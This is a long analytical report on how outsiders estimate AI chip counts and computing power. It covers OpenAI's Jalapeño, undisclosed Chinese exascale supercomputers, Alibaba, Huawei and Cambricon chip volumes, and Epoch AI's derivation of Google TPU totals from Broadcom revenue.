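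By then, AI Fire's newsletter item *OpenAI's $18B AI chip project faces Microsoft pushback* had already reported the codename, along with the size and cost of the first phase, 1.3 gigawatts for $18 billion. Broadcom would finance this phase only if Microsoft agreed to buy 40 percent of the first batch, and Microsoft had not signed.

Jalapeño's specifications followed in August at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip designers. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists a power rating of 700 watts and peak speeds of 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in an 8-bit format and 13.4 × 10¹⁵ in a 4-bit one. The 4-bit speed is about four times the 8-bit speed, so an outsider who knew only the 4-bit figure and assumed the usual factor of two would have overestimated the 8-bit speed by a factor of about two. The H100 runs at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8-bit, so one Jalapeño counts as roughly 1.7 H100-equivalents.

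OpenAI published its first benchmarks in the same week. In OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak throughput on three openly available models. Shan and colleagues watched some of the runs in OpenAI's lab, but they call the comparison somewhat unfair. Jalapeño will really compete with Nvidia's newer Rubin, which was already starting to reach customers. Google's late announcements had made its chips look old, and OpenAI's early one had the opposite effect. (Against the first public Rubin results, Shan and colleagues still found Jalapeño ahead on output per megawatt.)

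### Has deployment begun?

On 25 August OpenAI wrote that it was still qualifying Jalapeño for production and planned to begin deploying it by the end of the year. About a week later Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that Broadcom had started shipping the chip in the quarter that ended on 2 August. Both statements can be true if Broadcom was shipping samples. That would fit what Shan and colleagues wrote in late August, that OpenAI was still some time away from having more than engineering samples. They expected production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the output at the end of that year.

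As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public report that Jalapeño has started serving users. *Broadcom Is Building OpenAI’s Secret Answer to Nvidia* (Sirois, 2026), an investor's column of 2 December, still relied on Tan's statement from September. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no Jalapeño systems are running, because a small pilot could go on for weeks without outsiders noticing, and *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026.

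The plans for 2027 are much larger. Tan expects OpenAI to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño that year. He did not give a number of chips, but Shan and colleagues describe the racks closely enough for an estimate. A set of 128 chips with its host computers draws about 160 kilowatts, so:

160 kW ÷ 128 chips = 1.25 kW per chip

1.3 GW ÷ 1.25 kW per chip ≈ 1.04 million chips

That would be about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. If the 1.3 gigawatts must also power cooling and other building loads, there would be fewer chips, about 870,000 with a 20 percent overhead. An analyst who knew only the chip's own 700-watt rating would estimate almost 1.9 million chips.

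All this depends on a forecast, and the forecasts for Jalapeño have changed. In June, Tan said gigawatt-scale data centers would begin in 2026, though OpenAI told reporters that significant volume would come a year later, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). In August, Shan and colleagues gave the next goal as 100 megawatts, or about 80,000 chips. At the same power per chip, the 10 gigawatts announced in October 2025 would be roughly 8 million chips. None of this planned capacity should be counted in an estimate of OpenAI's current compute.

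Anthropic disclosed its chip plans at an even earlier stage. According to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed on 5 August 2026 that the company plans to design a chip alongside its future models. Anthropic was still assembling the design team at the time. Rumors had circulated since April, and in June The Information had reported that Samsung might manufacture the chip.

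### Why companies keep quiet, and why they talk

Competition is the obvious reason for secrecy, and it explains why Google hid the first TPU fairly well. It is a weaker reason to hide a chip's existence now that most large AI companies have a chip or are working on one, since a rival learns little from hearing that OpenAI does too. The design is more useful to a rival, but OpenAI was already deep in development of a second generation when it gave its Hot Chips talk, so anyone who copied Jalapeño from the slides would be competing with its successor.

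Google also had few outsiders to inform while it kept TPUs mainly for its own use. The Chip Letter's *TPU Mania* suggests that Google waited so long to sell them because almost every likely buyer competed with its core businesses. A company that wants customers has to publish what its chip can do, which is probably the main reason Google now announces its chips earlier.

Selling to outside customers can't be the reason OpenAI announced Jalapeño, because the company is keeping the chip for internal use. *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* (Roach, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not ruled out a broader rollout, but Ho told Axios that the company needs so many of the chips that he can't imagine when it could sell any. Meta also uses its MTIA chips for its own services.

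Money is a better explanation in OpenAI's case. Google could fit its first TPUs into servers it already owned and pay for them itself. OpenAI's first phase needs $18 billion, and Broadcom has brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The lenders, landlords and partners in a project this large all have to know about the chip, and the Microsoft dispute shows how easily such negotiations leak. Investors also reward good news, and Broadcom's shares rose more than 9 percent on the day of the October announcement. On the day of the first benchmarks, OpenAI's finance chief published *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), which presents the company's chips, models and products as one system in which each layer strengthens the next, and which reads like a case to investors.

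Suppliers have their own reasons to disclose orders. Broadcom usually does not name its largest custom-chip customers, as The American Bazaar noted, but it has to persuade shareholders that its orders are real. The figure of 1.3 gigawatts for 2027 came from Broadcom's earnings call, where OpenAI had only limited control over what was said.

Bargaining with suppliers, often given as a motive for secrecy, is at least as good a reason to announce a chip. Patel and colleagues calculate that OpenAI saved about 30 percent on its whole Nvidia fleet before it had deployed a single TPU, because Nvidia wanted to keep its business and offered to invest in OpenAI instead of cutting prices. The calculation treats that investment as a discount, which is debatable. Still, an alternative chip gives a buyer leverage only if the supplier knows about it. The supplier should not learn that the alternative is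 late or scarce, however, so a company does best to publicize its chip without disclosing how many it has.

Recruiting probably matters too. Anthropic's plan became public while the company was advertising for chip designers and verification engineers, and anyone applying would almost certainly learn what it wanted to build.

### What stays private once a chip is public

For chips in service, the largest gap in public information is how many are running. Google publishes no figure, and Meta's is too vague to use. Some of this information is for sale. Patel and colleagues write that SemiAnalysis told its clients in early September 2025 that Anthropic would take at least a million TPUs, and the companies confirmed the deal in October. SemiAnalysis also sells its estimates of Jalapeño's production volumes. Investors who subscribe may therefore know more about a company's chips than a researcher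 or regulator who relies on public sources.

The date of first use is also uncertain even for announced chips. A cloud preview shows when customers could get a TPU, but Google may have been using it earlier. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* states that the company trains its models on the newest generations, but doesn't link particular models to particular chips. Patel and colleagues report that Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, but outsiders still have to guess which generation it used, how many chips and for how long.

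Rated speeds are public for most of these chips, but they aren't directly comparable. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia and AMD have an incentive to advertise the highest peak they can, while Google, with few outside customers, had little reason to inflate its own. In tests built to maximize throughput, they write, Nvidia's Hopper chips reached about 80 percent of their advertised peak and AMD's MI300 series only 50 to 70 percent. They believe TPUs come closer to their advertised peak. If so, converting TPUs into H100-equivalents by rated speed understates Google's compute stock. That bias may fade as Google starts to compete for the same buyers.

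Companies also rarely disclose how they divide work among their chips. Jalapeño can increase OpenAI's training compute even though OpenAI did not design it for training, because each Jalapeño that answers users can free Nvidia GPUs for training. An outsider might miss this and leave Jalapeño out of an estimate of training compute. With a million Jalapeños, OpenAI could free enough GPUs to train a much larger model without buying more. Its published plans for Jalapeño do not specify how much of the freed capacity it would use for training.

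## Chinese supercomputers and AI chips disclosed late or in part

Commercial considerations mostly determine when Google, Meta and OpenAI talk about their chips. Chinese laboratories and companies have another reason to be cautious, because publicity can lead the US government to cut them off from foreign suppliers. Since 2021 China has kept two of the world's fastest supercomputers out of the public ranking. Chinese state television showed an AI chip from the internet company Alibaba more than four months before Alibaba launched it.

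### How outsiders learned of two exascale machines

The TOP500 is a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, published every June and November. Operators enter voluntarily by running LINPACK, a test that solves a large system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and submitting the result. In 2021 Japan's Fugaku led the list with 442 petaflops (442 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), and no listed machine had reached one exaflop (10¹⁸ FLOP/s).

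On 26 October 2021, The Next Platform reported that two Chinese machines had passed one exaflop in March. Sunway OceanLight, which belongs to the national supercomputing center in Wuxi, had a peak speed of 1.3 exaflops and sustained 1.05 on LINPACK while drawing 35 megawatts. Tianhe-3 had reached almost the same speed. Both ran on processors designed in China. The report relied on one unnamed US-based source with knowledge of the Chinese program.

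The project was publicly known. Chinese officials and engineers had discussed three prototypes in public, and TOP500 had reported the goals for a finished machine, including a peak of one exaflop and at least 30 gigaflops per watt. But outsiders did not know when a full-size machine had started running. On 10 March 2021, The Next Platform was still writing about the "future" Sunway system. Its source later said the LINPACK run took place that same month.

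The first hint came in April, when a contact at a Chinese facility told The Next Platform about the results off the record. The contact was unhappy that so much engineering would go without international recognition, so someone had probably already decided not to announce the results. Collecting enough information to publish took another six months. In late September, The Next Platform still called China's plans "a bit of a mystery". An unsigned, undated reader comment under that article gives the Sunway machine's LINPACK speed as about 1.05 exaflops, but it may have been written after the October report.

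Meanwhile, Chinese scientists were describing the machine in research papers. In August, *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System* (2021) described the new SW26010-Pro processor, which has six groups of 65 cores each. In October, *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) reported that its largest experiment used 107,520 of these chips, with almost 42 million cores. OceanLight took 304 seconds to do a calculation that Google had said would take a conventional supercomputer 10,000 years. The paper won the Gordon Bell Prize, the most prestigious award for work done on supercomputers. Its readers knew that the machine was running and roughly how large it was.

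Less public information is available about Tianhe-3. David Kahaner, who runs an organization that follows Asian technology, told a supercomputing conference in November 2021 that it had a peak speed of 1.7 exaflops and a sustained speed of 1.3. He had heard this two days earlier, according to Data Center Dynamics, and said the previous month's report described an incomplete machine. HPCwire, a trade publication, found several sources who confirmed the main points of his talk, but did not name them.

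### Checking the leaked figures against the papers

Later papers make it possible to test what the unnamed source said about OceanLight. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives the machine 102,400 nodes with one processor each, and a 64-bit speed of 13.824 × 10¹² FLOP/s per processor:

102,400 processors × 13.824 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

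The leaked peak of 1.3 exaflops is 8 percent lower than 1.42 exaflops. It would correspond to about 94,000 processors, so the engineers may have run the test on part of the machine. The leaked LINPACK speed of 1.05 exaflops is believable because it would be 74 percent of the 1.42-exaflop peak, the same share that OceanLight's predecessor, Sunway TaihuLight, achieved with 93 petaflops out of 125.

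The power figure is more doubtful. Dividing 1.05 exaflops by 35 megawatts gives exactly 30 gigaflops per watt, the official target, while TaihuLight reached about 6. According to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*, the new chip moved from a 28-nanometer process to a 14-nanometer one. That improves efficiency, but a fivefold gain is a lot to expect from it, so the source may have been repeating the target.

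Some of the confusion at the time was about number formats. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* warned in 2021 that an "exaflop" means little unless the format is specified. The Gordon Bell team reported 4.4 exaflops using some 16-bit arithmetic, and a 2023 conference listing quoted in TechPowerUp's *Chinese Exascale Sunway Supercomputer has Over 40 Million Cores* (2023) gave 5 exaflops in mixed precision. Neither figure contradicts the LINPACK result of 1.05 exaflops, because LINPACK results for the TOP500 always use 64-bit arithmetic.

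For AI, the 16-bit speed matters more. Each processor runs at 55.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so 107,520 processors provide 5.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about as much as 6,000 H100s at the same precision. The machine was very large for AI in 2021 but is small by current standards.

### What BaGuaLu showed about training

In 2022 Ma, He and colleagues published *BaGuaLu*, a paper on training language models with over 37 million of OceanLight's cores. At 390 cores per processor, that is about 96,000 processors, nearly the whole machine. They trained a 14.5-trillion-parameter model at just over one exaflop in mixed precision, and reported that the system could handle models with up to 174 trillion parameters.

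One exaflop is about 19 percent of the rated 16-bit speed of 96,000 processors. Epoch AI's usual range for large runs is 30 to 50 percent, so an outsider who applied that range to OceanLight would have overestimated its training speed by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

A model with 174 trillion parameters would fit in the machine's memory. Each processor has 96 gigabytes, which gives 9.2 petabytes across 96,000 processors, and a common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 petabytes for the whole model. But the paper was a demonstration of speed and scale, and fitting a model into memory and running some training steps is far from finishing its training. These were also mixture-of-experts models, so using all 174 trillion parameters in the operation-count formula would greatly overstate the number of operations.

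At one exaflop, the machine performs 8.6 × 10²² FLOP a day, so in about four days it could match the roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. In ninety days it could perform 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. China therefore had a machine in 2021 that could train a model well beyond GPT-3 without Nvidia chips. Probably no one used it for a ninety-day training run, because many groups share a national supercomputer to simulate flames, materials and quantum systems.

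The published hardware figures are quite precise, much more so than most estimates of commercial chips. *New Sunway*, a page of technical notes on the machine, lists two values for the processor's 64-bit speed from different sources, 13.8 × 10¹² and 14.03 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which differ by less than 2 percent.

Training on this scale has since moved to GPUs. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) reports 2.012 exaflops on 12,288 GPUs at an average utilization of 32.9 percent, twice the original speed with about an eighth as many chips. Dividing the total speed by the number of GPUs and the utilization gives a rated speed of about 500 × 10¹² FLOP/s per GPU, half that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. An outsider could estimate the speed of a chip whose maker had published nothing about it in the same way, if its users reported the same figures.

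### What the public ranking showed meanwhile

Fugaku was still first on the November 2021 list. TOP500 (2021) mentioned reports of several Chinese exaflop systems and noted that no results had been submitted for them. China's fastest entry, TaihuLight, had less than a tenth of OceanLight's reported speed.

The Top500 list could also overstate China's position. In 2022 it included 173 Chinese systems and 126 American ones, which put China ahead by number of entries even though it was far behind at the top of the ranking. Jack Dongarra, who created the LINPACK benchmark, said in the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500* that the performance of OceanLight and Tianhe-3 "remains a mystery". He was less pessimistic in a comment quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*, saying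 that research papers had given outsiders a general idea of the machines' design and capability.

Sanctions are the usual explanation for why Chinese operators disclose so little about their supercomputers. The US Entity List names organizations that American firms may not supply without a license, and *Who is the strongest computer in the world* (2022) dates the additions of Chinese supercomputing centers and chip firms to 2015, June 2019 and April 2021. HPCwire claimed that Chinese operators provisionally entered two machines in the Top500 list in 2019, at about 260 and 315 petaflops, and withdrew them before publication. Either would have ranked above the official leader, which reached 148.6 petaflops. The South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* reported that the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, linked the reluctance to disclose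 partly to the risk of sanctions.

This explains 2019 better than the later years. By April 2021 the United States had sanctioned the Wuxi center and Phytium, which makes Tianhe-3's processors, so silence could no longer prevent those sanctions, though it could still protect their suppliers. The Next Platform collected other theories from laboratory leaders in the United States, Japan and Europe. One was that China did not want to hold first place for only a few months before the Americans switched on Frontier, a faster machine.

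China returned to the top in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that sustained 2.198 exaflops. Kahaner had said in 2021 that a two-exaflop system was planned for Shenzhen in 2022, though with a different processor. The 2025 flame-simulation paper describes a 256-node "LS pilot system" that used LineShine's chip, the LX2, about nine months before the Shenzhen center presented the full machine in May 2026.

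The LineShine entry gives outsiders more than most chip companies do. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists 13.79 million cores in total and 304 per processor, along with the peak speed and the power draw. Using the exact core count from Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026):

13,789,440 cores ÷ 304 cores per processor = 45,360 processors

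Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) were surprised less by the system's speed than by the decision to submit it, which they took as a bid for recognition of Chinese chip design. The November 2026 list includes 18 systems from China and 163 from the United States, and TOP500 (2026) notes that no other big Chinese system was reported. If the 2021 figures are right, Tianhe-3 and OceanLight would rank fourth and fifth today.

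Private AI companies mostly stay off the list as well. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, told The Express Tribune that LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies entered their systems.

### Alibaba's chip on state television

On 16 September 2025 the state broadcaster CCTV covered a visit by Premier Li Qiang to a data center that the telecom company China Unicom was building in Qinghai province. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head PPU Lands China Unicom Deal, Reportedly Matches NVIDIA H20 Performance* (2025) says the broadcast "unexpectedly" showed a table comparing Nvidia's AI chips with Chinese ones, including the PPU from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head.

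CCTV also showed how many chips the center had. According to The Standard's *China spotlights major data center project using domestic chips*, the center had installed nearly 23,000 Chinese accelerators with a combined 3,579 petaflops, and about 72 percent of them came from T-Head. That is roughly 16,500 T-Head chips installed at one site before the company had launched the product.

Much of the press coverage concentrated on whether the PPU matched the H20, the reduced-speed chip that Nvidia designed for China. Tom's Hardware described a chart that implied parity. A table of specifications is not a test, but the site's totals allow a rough check:

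3,579 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 23,000 chips ≈ 156 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip

The H20 performs 148 × 10¹² operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the claim is plausible if the petaflops are also 16-bit. However, the average covers several makers' chips, so the PPU could be somewhat faster or slower.

T-Head put the chip on its website on 29 January 2026 under the name Zhenwu 810E. Caixin Global (2026) identified it as the PPU shown in the CCTV footage and placed it between Nvidia's A800 and H20. The disclosure lag was therefore at least four and a half months. It was probably much longer, since T-Head first had to have 16,500 chips made and China Unicom had to install them.

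In April 2026 Alibaba and China Telecom opened a site in Guangdong with 10,000 Zhenwu chips. Quartz (2026) reported that they expect to expand it to 100,000. T-Head must have made at least roughly 26,500 chips to supply the two sites.

T-Head has since moved from announcing its chips late to announcing them early, as Google did. It launched the M890 in May 2026 and presented the V900 on 22 September. Zhang (2026) reports in *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* that mass production of the V900 is planned for the first quarter of 2027. A month before the presentation, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected the "second-generation T-Head chip" to tape out and enter production in the second half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). If he meant the V900, either the schedule slipped or he was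 counting the first small batches as production.

Alibaba also seems to have a financial reason for disclosing more. Cao (2026) writes in *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet* that the company has become more vocal about T-Head this year while reportedly preparing to list it on the stock market. Some of its announcements are easy to misread as chip counts. For example, Wu said that one cluster can hold up to 500,000 V900s (*Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip*, 2026), but that is a design limit for a chip not yet in mass production.

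### Counting Huawei's chips without accounts

Huawei's Ascend chips are China's leading domestic accelerators, but the usual sources on chip volumes are of little use for them. Huawei is not publicly traded, so it holds no earnings calls where analysts could ask about Ascend sales, and its accounts do not give the number of chips. Observers therefore can't estimate volumes from revenue, as they can for Nvidia. Foundry accounts don't help much either, because foundries report total sales, not how many chips they made for each customer. Huawei also used chips made by TSMC in Taiwan until the US tightened its export controls, so even a perfect count of Chinese production would miss part of the supply.

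Outsiders rely instead on journalists and research firms with contacts in the supply chain. Epoch AI has compiled their figures for the Ascend 910B and the newer, faster 910C.

| Estimate | 910B in 2024 | 910C in 2024 | 910B in 2025 | 910C in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | 200,000 | — | — | — |
| 36kr (Chinese technology news) | about 400,000 | — | — | — |
| Bernstein (investment research) | 450,000 | — | 350,000 | 350,000 |
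| SemiAnalysis | 450,000 | about 50,000 | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Bloomberg | — | — | — | about 300,000 |
| Epoch AI's best estimate | about 400,000 | about 50,000 | about 200,000 | about 600,000 |

The Financial Times figure for the 910B in 2024 is half of 36kr's and less than half of those from the two research firms. The three higher figures could share the same mistake if they relied on the same suppliers. Epoch favors the higher figures. Its 90 percent interval for Huawei's total 2024 output is 130,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents, and using the Financial Times figure would put the total at about 110,000, just below that range.

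The US Commerce Department gave an even lower figure for 2025: 200,000 Ascend chips of all types, compared with Epoch's 800,000. Epoch suggests the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. If so, both figures could be right despite the fourfold difference.

Total computing power depends as much on the mix of chips as on their number. SemiAnalysis expected 15 percent more Ascends in 2025 than Bernstein did, but because more of them were 910Cs, its figures imply about 40 percent more computing power. Published speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, depending on the version. Epoch estimates 530,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, relying mainly on SemiAnalysis's work because it is the most detailed.

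### Cambricon's accounts and the figures for 2026

Outside observers can sometimes count a Chinese chip company's output despite export controls. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer listed in Shanghai, reported in its 2025 annual report that it made 127,673 chips that year and sold 117,436. Nvidia and Google do not routinely publish chip counts this exact.

The report covers all of Cambricon's products, so Epoch has to separate the company's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, from small chips for other devices. Production grew by 409.84 percent in 2025, which puts 2024 production at about 25,000 chips. Epoch treats all of those as Siyuan 590s and assumes the remaining 14,000 or so chips sold in 2024 were small ones. It then estimates a price for the small chips from their revenue and subtracts about 7,200 of them from 2025 sales, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s.

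The weak step here is assuming that the gap between production and sales consists of small chips. The production total includes small chips too, and Cambricon may have sold some chips from stock. This makes little difference to the 2025 result, since the whole correction is only 6 percent. The 2024 figure also has some independent support. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 of the chips, or 80 percent, and 79 percent of Cambricon's revenue came from its largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance.

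At Epoch's rate of 0.26 H100-equivalents per chip, Cambricon's 2025 sales come to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a twentieth of Huawei's. Cambricon, the best-documented Chinese designer, is therefore a small part of the total, and most of the uncertainty is about Huawei.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* focuses on the largest designers and omits T-Head. Epoch believes the designers it omits account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, partly because it would expect to hear about any company that had reached AMD's scale. That reasoning is weakest for companies that disclose little, but the known T-Head sites are too small to cast doubt on the estimate. If a Zhenwu 810E is about as fast as an H20, even the 100,000 chips planned for Guangdong would add only about 15,000 H100-equivalents, compared with more than 10 million sold worldwide in 2025.

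Most public figures for 2026 are targets. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips, more than four times its 2025 sales, but did not expect to mass-produce its next model, the Siyuan 690, until the second half of the year. Bloomberg also reported that Huawei planned to double its output of the 910C. Based on Bloomberg's count for 2025, that would be 600,000 chips, but Epoch estimates that Huawei already made that many in 2025. Doubling Epoch's figure would give 1.2 million.

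## Counting Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 from outside

Google and Amazon run the two largest in-house chip programs, and neither regularly reports how many chips it makes or installs. Epoch AI published estimates for both on 8 January 2026, in a database of AI chip sales that put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By the end of March, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36 percent and cut its count of Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip, by 44 percent. Between the original estimates and the revisions, Amazon disclosed one number and Google disclosed nothing new.

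### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, so the calculation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the AI semiconductor revenue that Broadcom reports each quarter. It came to $12.2 billion in the 2024 fiscal year and almost exactly $20 billion in 2025. Part of that is networking equipment, which connects accelerators to each other. Broadcom's managers have told investors that custom accelerators bring in 65 to 70 percent, and for 2025 Epoch uses 65 percent:

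2024: $12.2 billion × 65–70% ≈ $8–8.5 billion

2025: $20 billion × 65% = $13 billion

Broadcom had two main customers for custom accelerators in 2024, Google and Meta. Subtracting Meta's $987 million from the 2024 figure leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for Google.

Epoch estimates Google's 2025 spending on TPUs in three ways. Google's capital expenditure rose by about 75 percent, and if TPU spending rose equally fast, it reached $12 to 13 billion. Analysts' estimates suggest that Google accounts for roughly 90 percent of Broadcom's custom-accelerator revenue, which gives about $12 billion. Other analysts' models of the same revenue give $11 to 13 billion. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysts all work from the same Broadcom accounts and the first method assumes that TPUs took the same share of Google's investment in both years. Still, an error of more than 20 percent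 at this stage seems unlikely, since Google can't have spent more than Broadcom took in.

### What Google pays for a chip

Broadcom doesn't publish a price list, so Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds a profit margin. The production cost has four parts:

- the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, estimated from the price of a silicon wafer, the size of the die and the share of dies that work
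- high-bandwidth memory, estimated from its capacity and the going price for that type of memory
- advanced packaging, the TSMC process that joins the die and the memory
- the circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing

For the v6e, which made up most of Google's purchases in 2025, the total is $1,600 to $1,900. The price then follows from Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production cost:

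price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

With a cost of $1,750 and a margin of 57.5 percent, a v6e sells for about $4,120, close to Epoch's median of $4,100. The margin is less certain than the cost. Epoch considers anything from 50 to 65 percent plausible, which at the same cost gives a price between $3,500 and $5,000.

The evidence for the margin is mostly hints. In early 2024 Broadcom's Hock Tan said custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then around 75 percent. In 2025 Broadcom repeatedly said they were lower. The bank UBS estimated 55 percent. In early 2026 Tan firmly rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50 percent and implied something nearer 60 to 65. He may have overstated the margin, since he was speaking to investors, who like high margins.

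Other price estimates provide a partial check on Epoch's. One semiconductor research firm puts the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000, all close to Epoch's figures. But it prices the v7, which Google sells as Ironwood, at $8,000, while Epoch estimates $12,000. Epoch's figure is probably closer to the true price, since The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000. If the lower price were right, the same spending would have bought 50 percent more v7s.

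### How many chips $12 billion buys

If Google spent $12 billion on chips in 2025, the number it got would depend on which ones it bought. The table divides that sum by Epoch AI's median prices, then converts the resulting chip counts using the ratios in its quarterly data.

| If Google had bought only | Price per chip | Chips for $12 billion | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
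|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 4.4 million | 0.20 | 0.9 million |
| v5p | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 0.46 | 0.9 million |
| v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 0.93 | 2.7 million |
| v7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.33 | 2.3 million |

The v7 row has the fewest chips but more than twice the computing power of the v5e row, which has the most chips. An analyst who knew exactly how much Google spent could therefore still be wrong by a factor of four about the number of chips and a factor of three about their computing power. The uncertainty about Broadcom's revenue is minor by comparison.

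The mix of TPU generations matters a great deal, but it has the least public evidence. To estimate it, Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts, and on the dates when Google offered each chip to cloud customers. The experts say Google tends to switch a production line from one chip to its successor with little overlap, whereas Nvidia and AMD overlap their generations for several quarters. Google runs roughly two lines at once, one for cheaper chips designed mainly for inference (v4, v5e, v6e) and one for chips designed for training (v5p, v7).

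Epoch combines the uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input, such as the margin, the cost of memory or the v6e's share of production, and calculates the resulting number of chips. Epoch publishes the median result and the range that contains the middle 90 percent. For the v6e in the third quarter of 2025, the median is about 730,000 chips and the range is 563,000 to 921,000.

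Such a range covers only the uncertainties that the analysts included in the model. If they misunderstand how Google moves from one TPU generation to the next, every simulated outcome will contain the same error.

### The revision of January 2026

Epoch AI revised its estimates three weeks after the first release, after experts told it that Google moved to new TPU generations faster than its model assumed. According to Epoch's *Changelog*, the 29 January revision removed the TPU v3 from the 2022 figures, gave the v5p a larger share of 2024, had v5e production end by the close of that year and made the v6e dominant by the first quarter of 2025. Epoch also narrowed its range for Broadcom's margin in the years after 2023 from 50–70 percent to 50–65 percent.

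The new version had 5.28 percent more chips than the old one, 2.73 percent higher total cost and 36 percent more computing power.

The computing power could rise so much more than the chip count because the v6e provides about three times as much computing power per dollar as the v5e. At Epoch's prices, a billion dollars buys about 370,000 v5e chips, equivalent to 74,000 H100s, or about 244,000 v6e chips, equivalent to 226,000 H100s. On its own, a faster switch to the v6e would have lowered Epoch's chip count. But the lower margins made every chip cheaper, so the same revenue paid for more of them. The two changes probably nearly canceled out in the chip count, but not in the computing power.

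The revision barely changed the estimated number of TPUs. Epoch AI says most of its 90 percent ranges extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and a 36 percent change falls within that. But the revision came from better advice about production schedules, and advice from another expert could change the figure again.

### TPU totals up to the third quarter of 2026

Epoch AI's revised quarterly data for 2025 add up to about 2.35 million TPUs, or about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, up to 2 November, when Broadcom's fiscal year ended. Of these TPUs, 87 percent are v6e chips. For the whole fourth quarter, Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip shipments by supplier, gives Google 976,000 H100-equivalents, about 22 percent of the total for the suppliers in the chart. Nvidia has 65.5 percent and Amazon 5 percent.

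Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second. That implies around 485,000 in the second quarter. The computing power shipped grew more than the number of chips, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster.

Epoch's data for a year earlier, the third quarter of 2025, contain almost the same number of TPUs, about 780,000, worth 0.8 million H100-equivalents. The combined speed of the TPUs therefore grew 2.5-fold in a year. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has also risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so Google seems to have kept its share but not to have increased it much.

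Forecasts of TPU production look high compared with these figures. Peddie reports in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* that forecasts for 2026 rose from about 2 million chips to about 4 million. Broadcom shipped about 1.3 million in the second and third quarters combined, so the other two quarters would have to supply about 2.7 million. The 4 million forecast could be right only if fourth-quarter shipments are enormous or many chips leave the factory long before they ship.

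The method is getting harder to use as Broadcom gains custom-chip customers. In 2024, Epoch could subtract one other customer's share from Broadcom's custom-chip revenue and attribute the rest to Google. By June 2026, Tan was discussing orders from OpenAI, Meta and two further customers whose shipments would begin late in the year, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). HSBC expected Google to make up 78 percent of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026.

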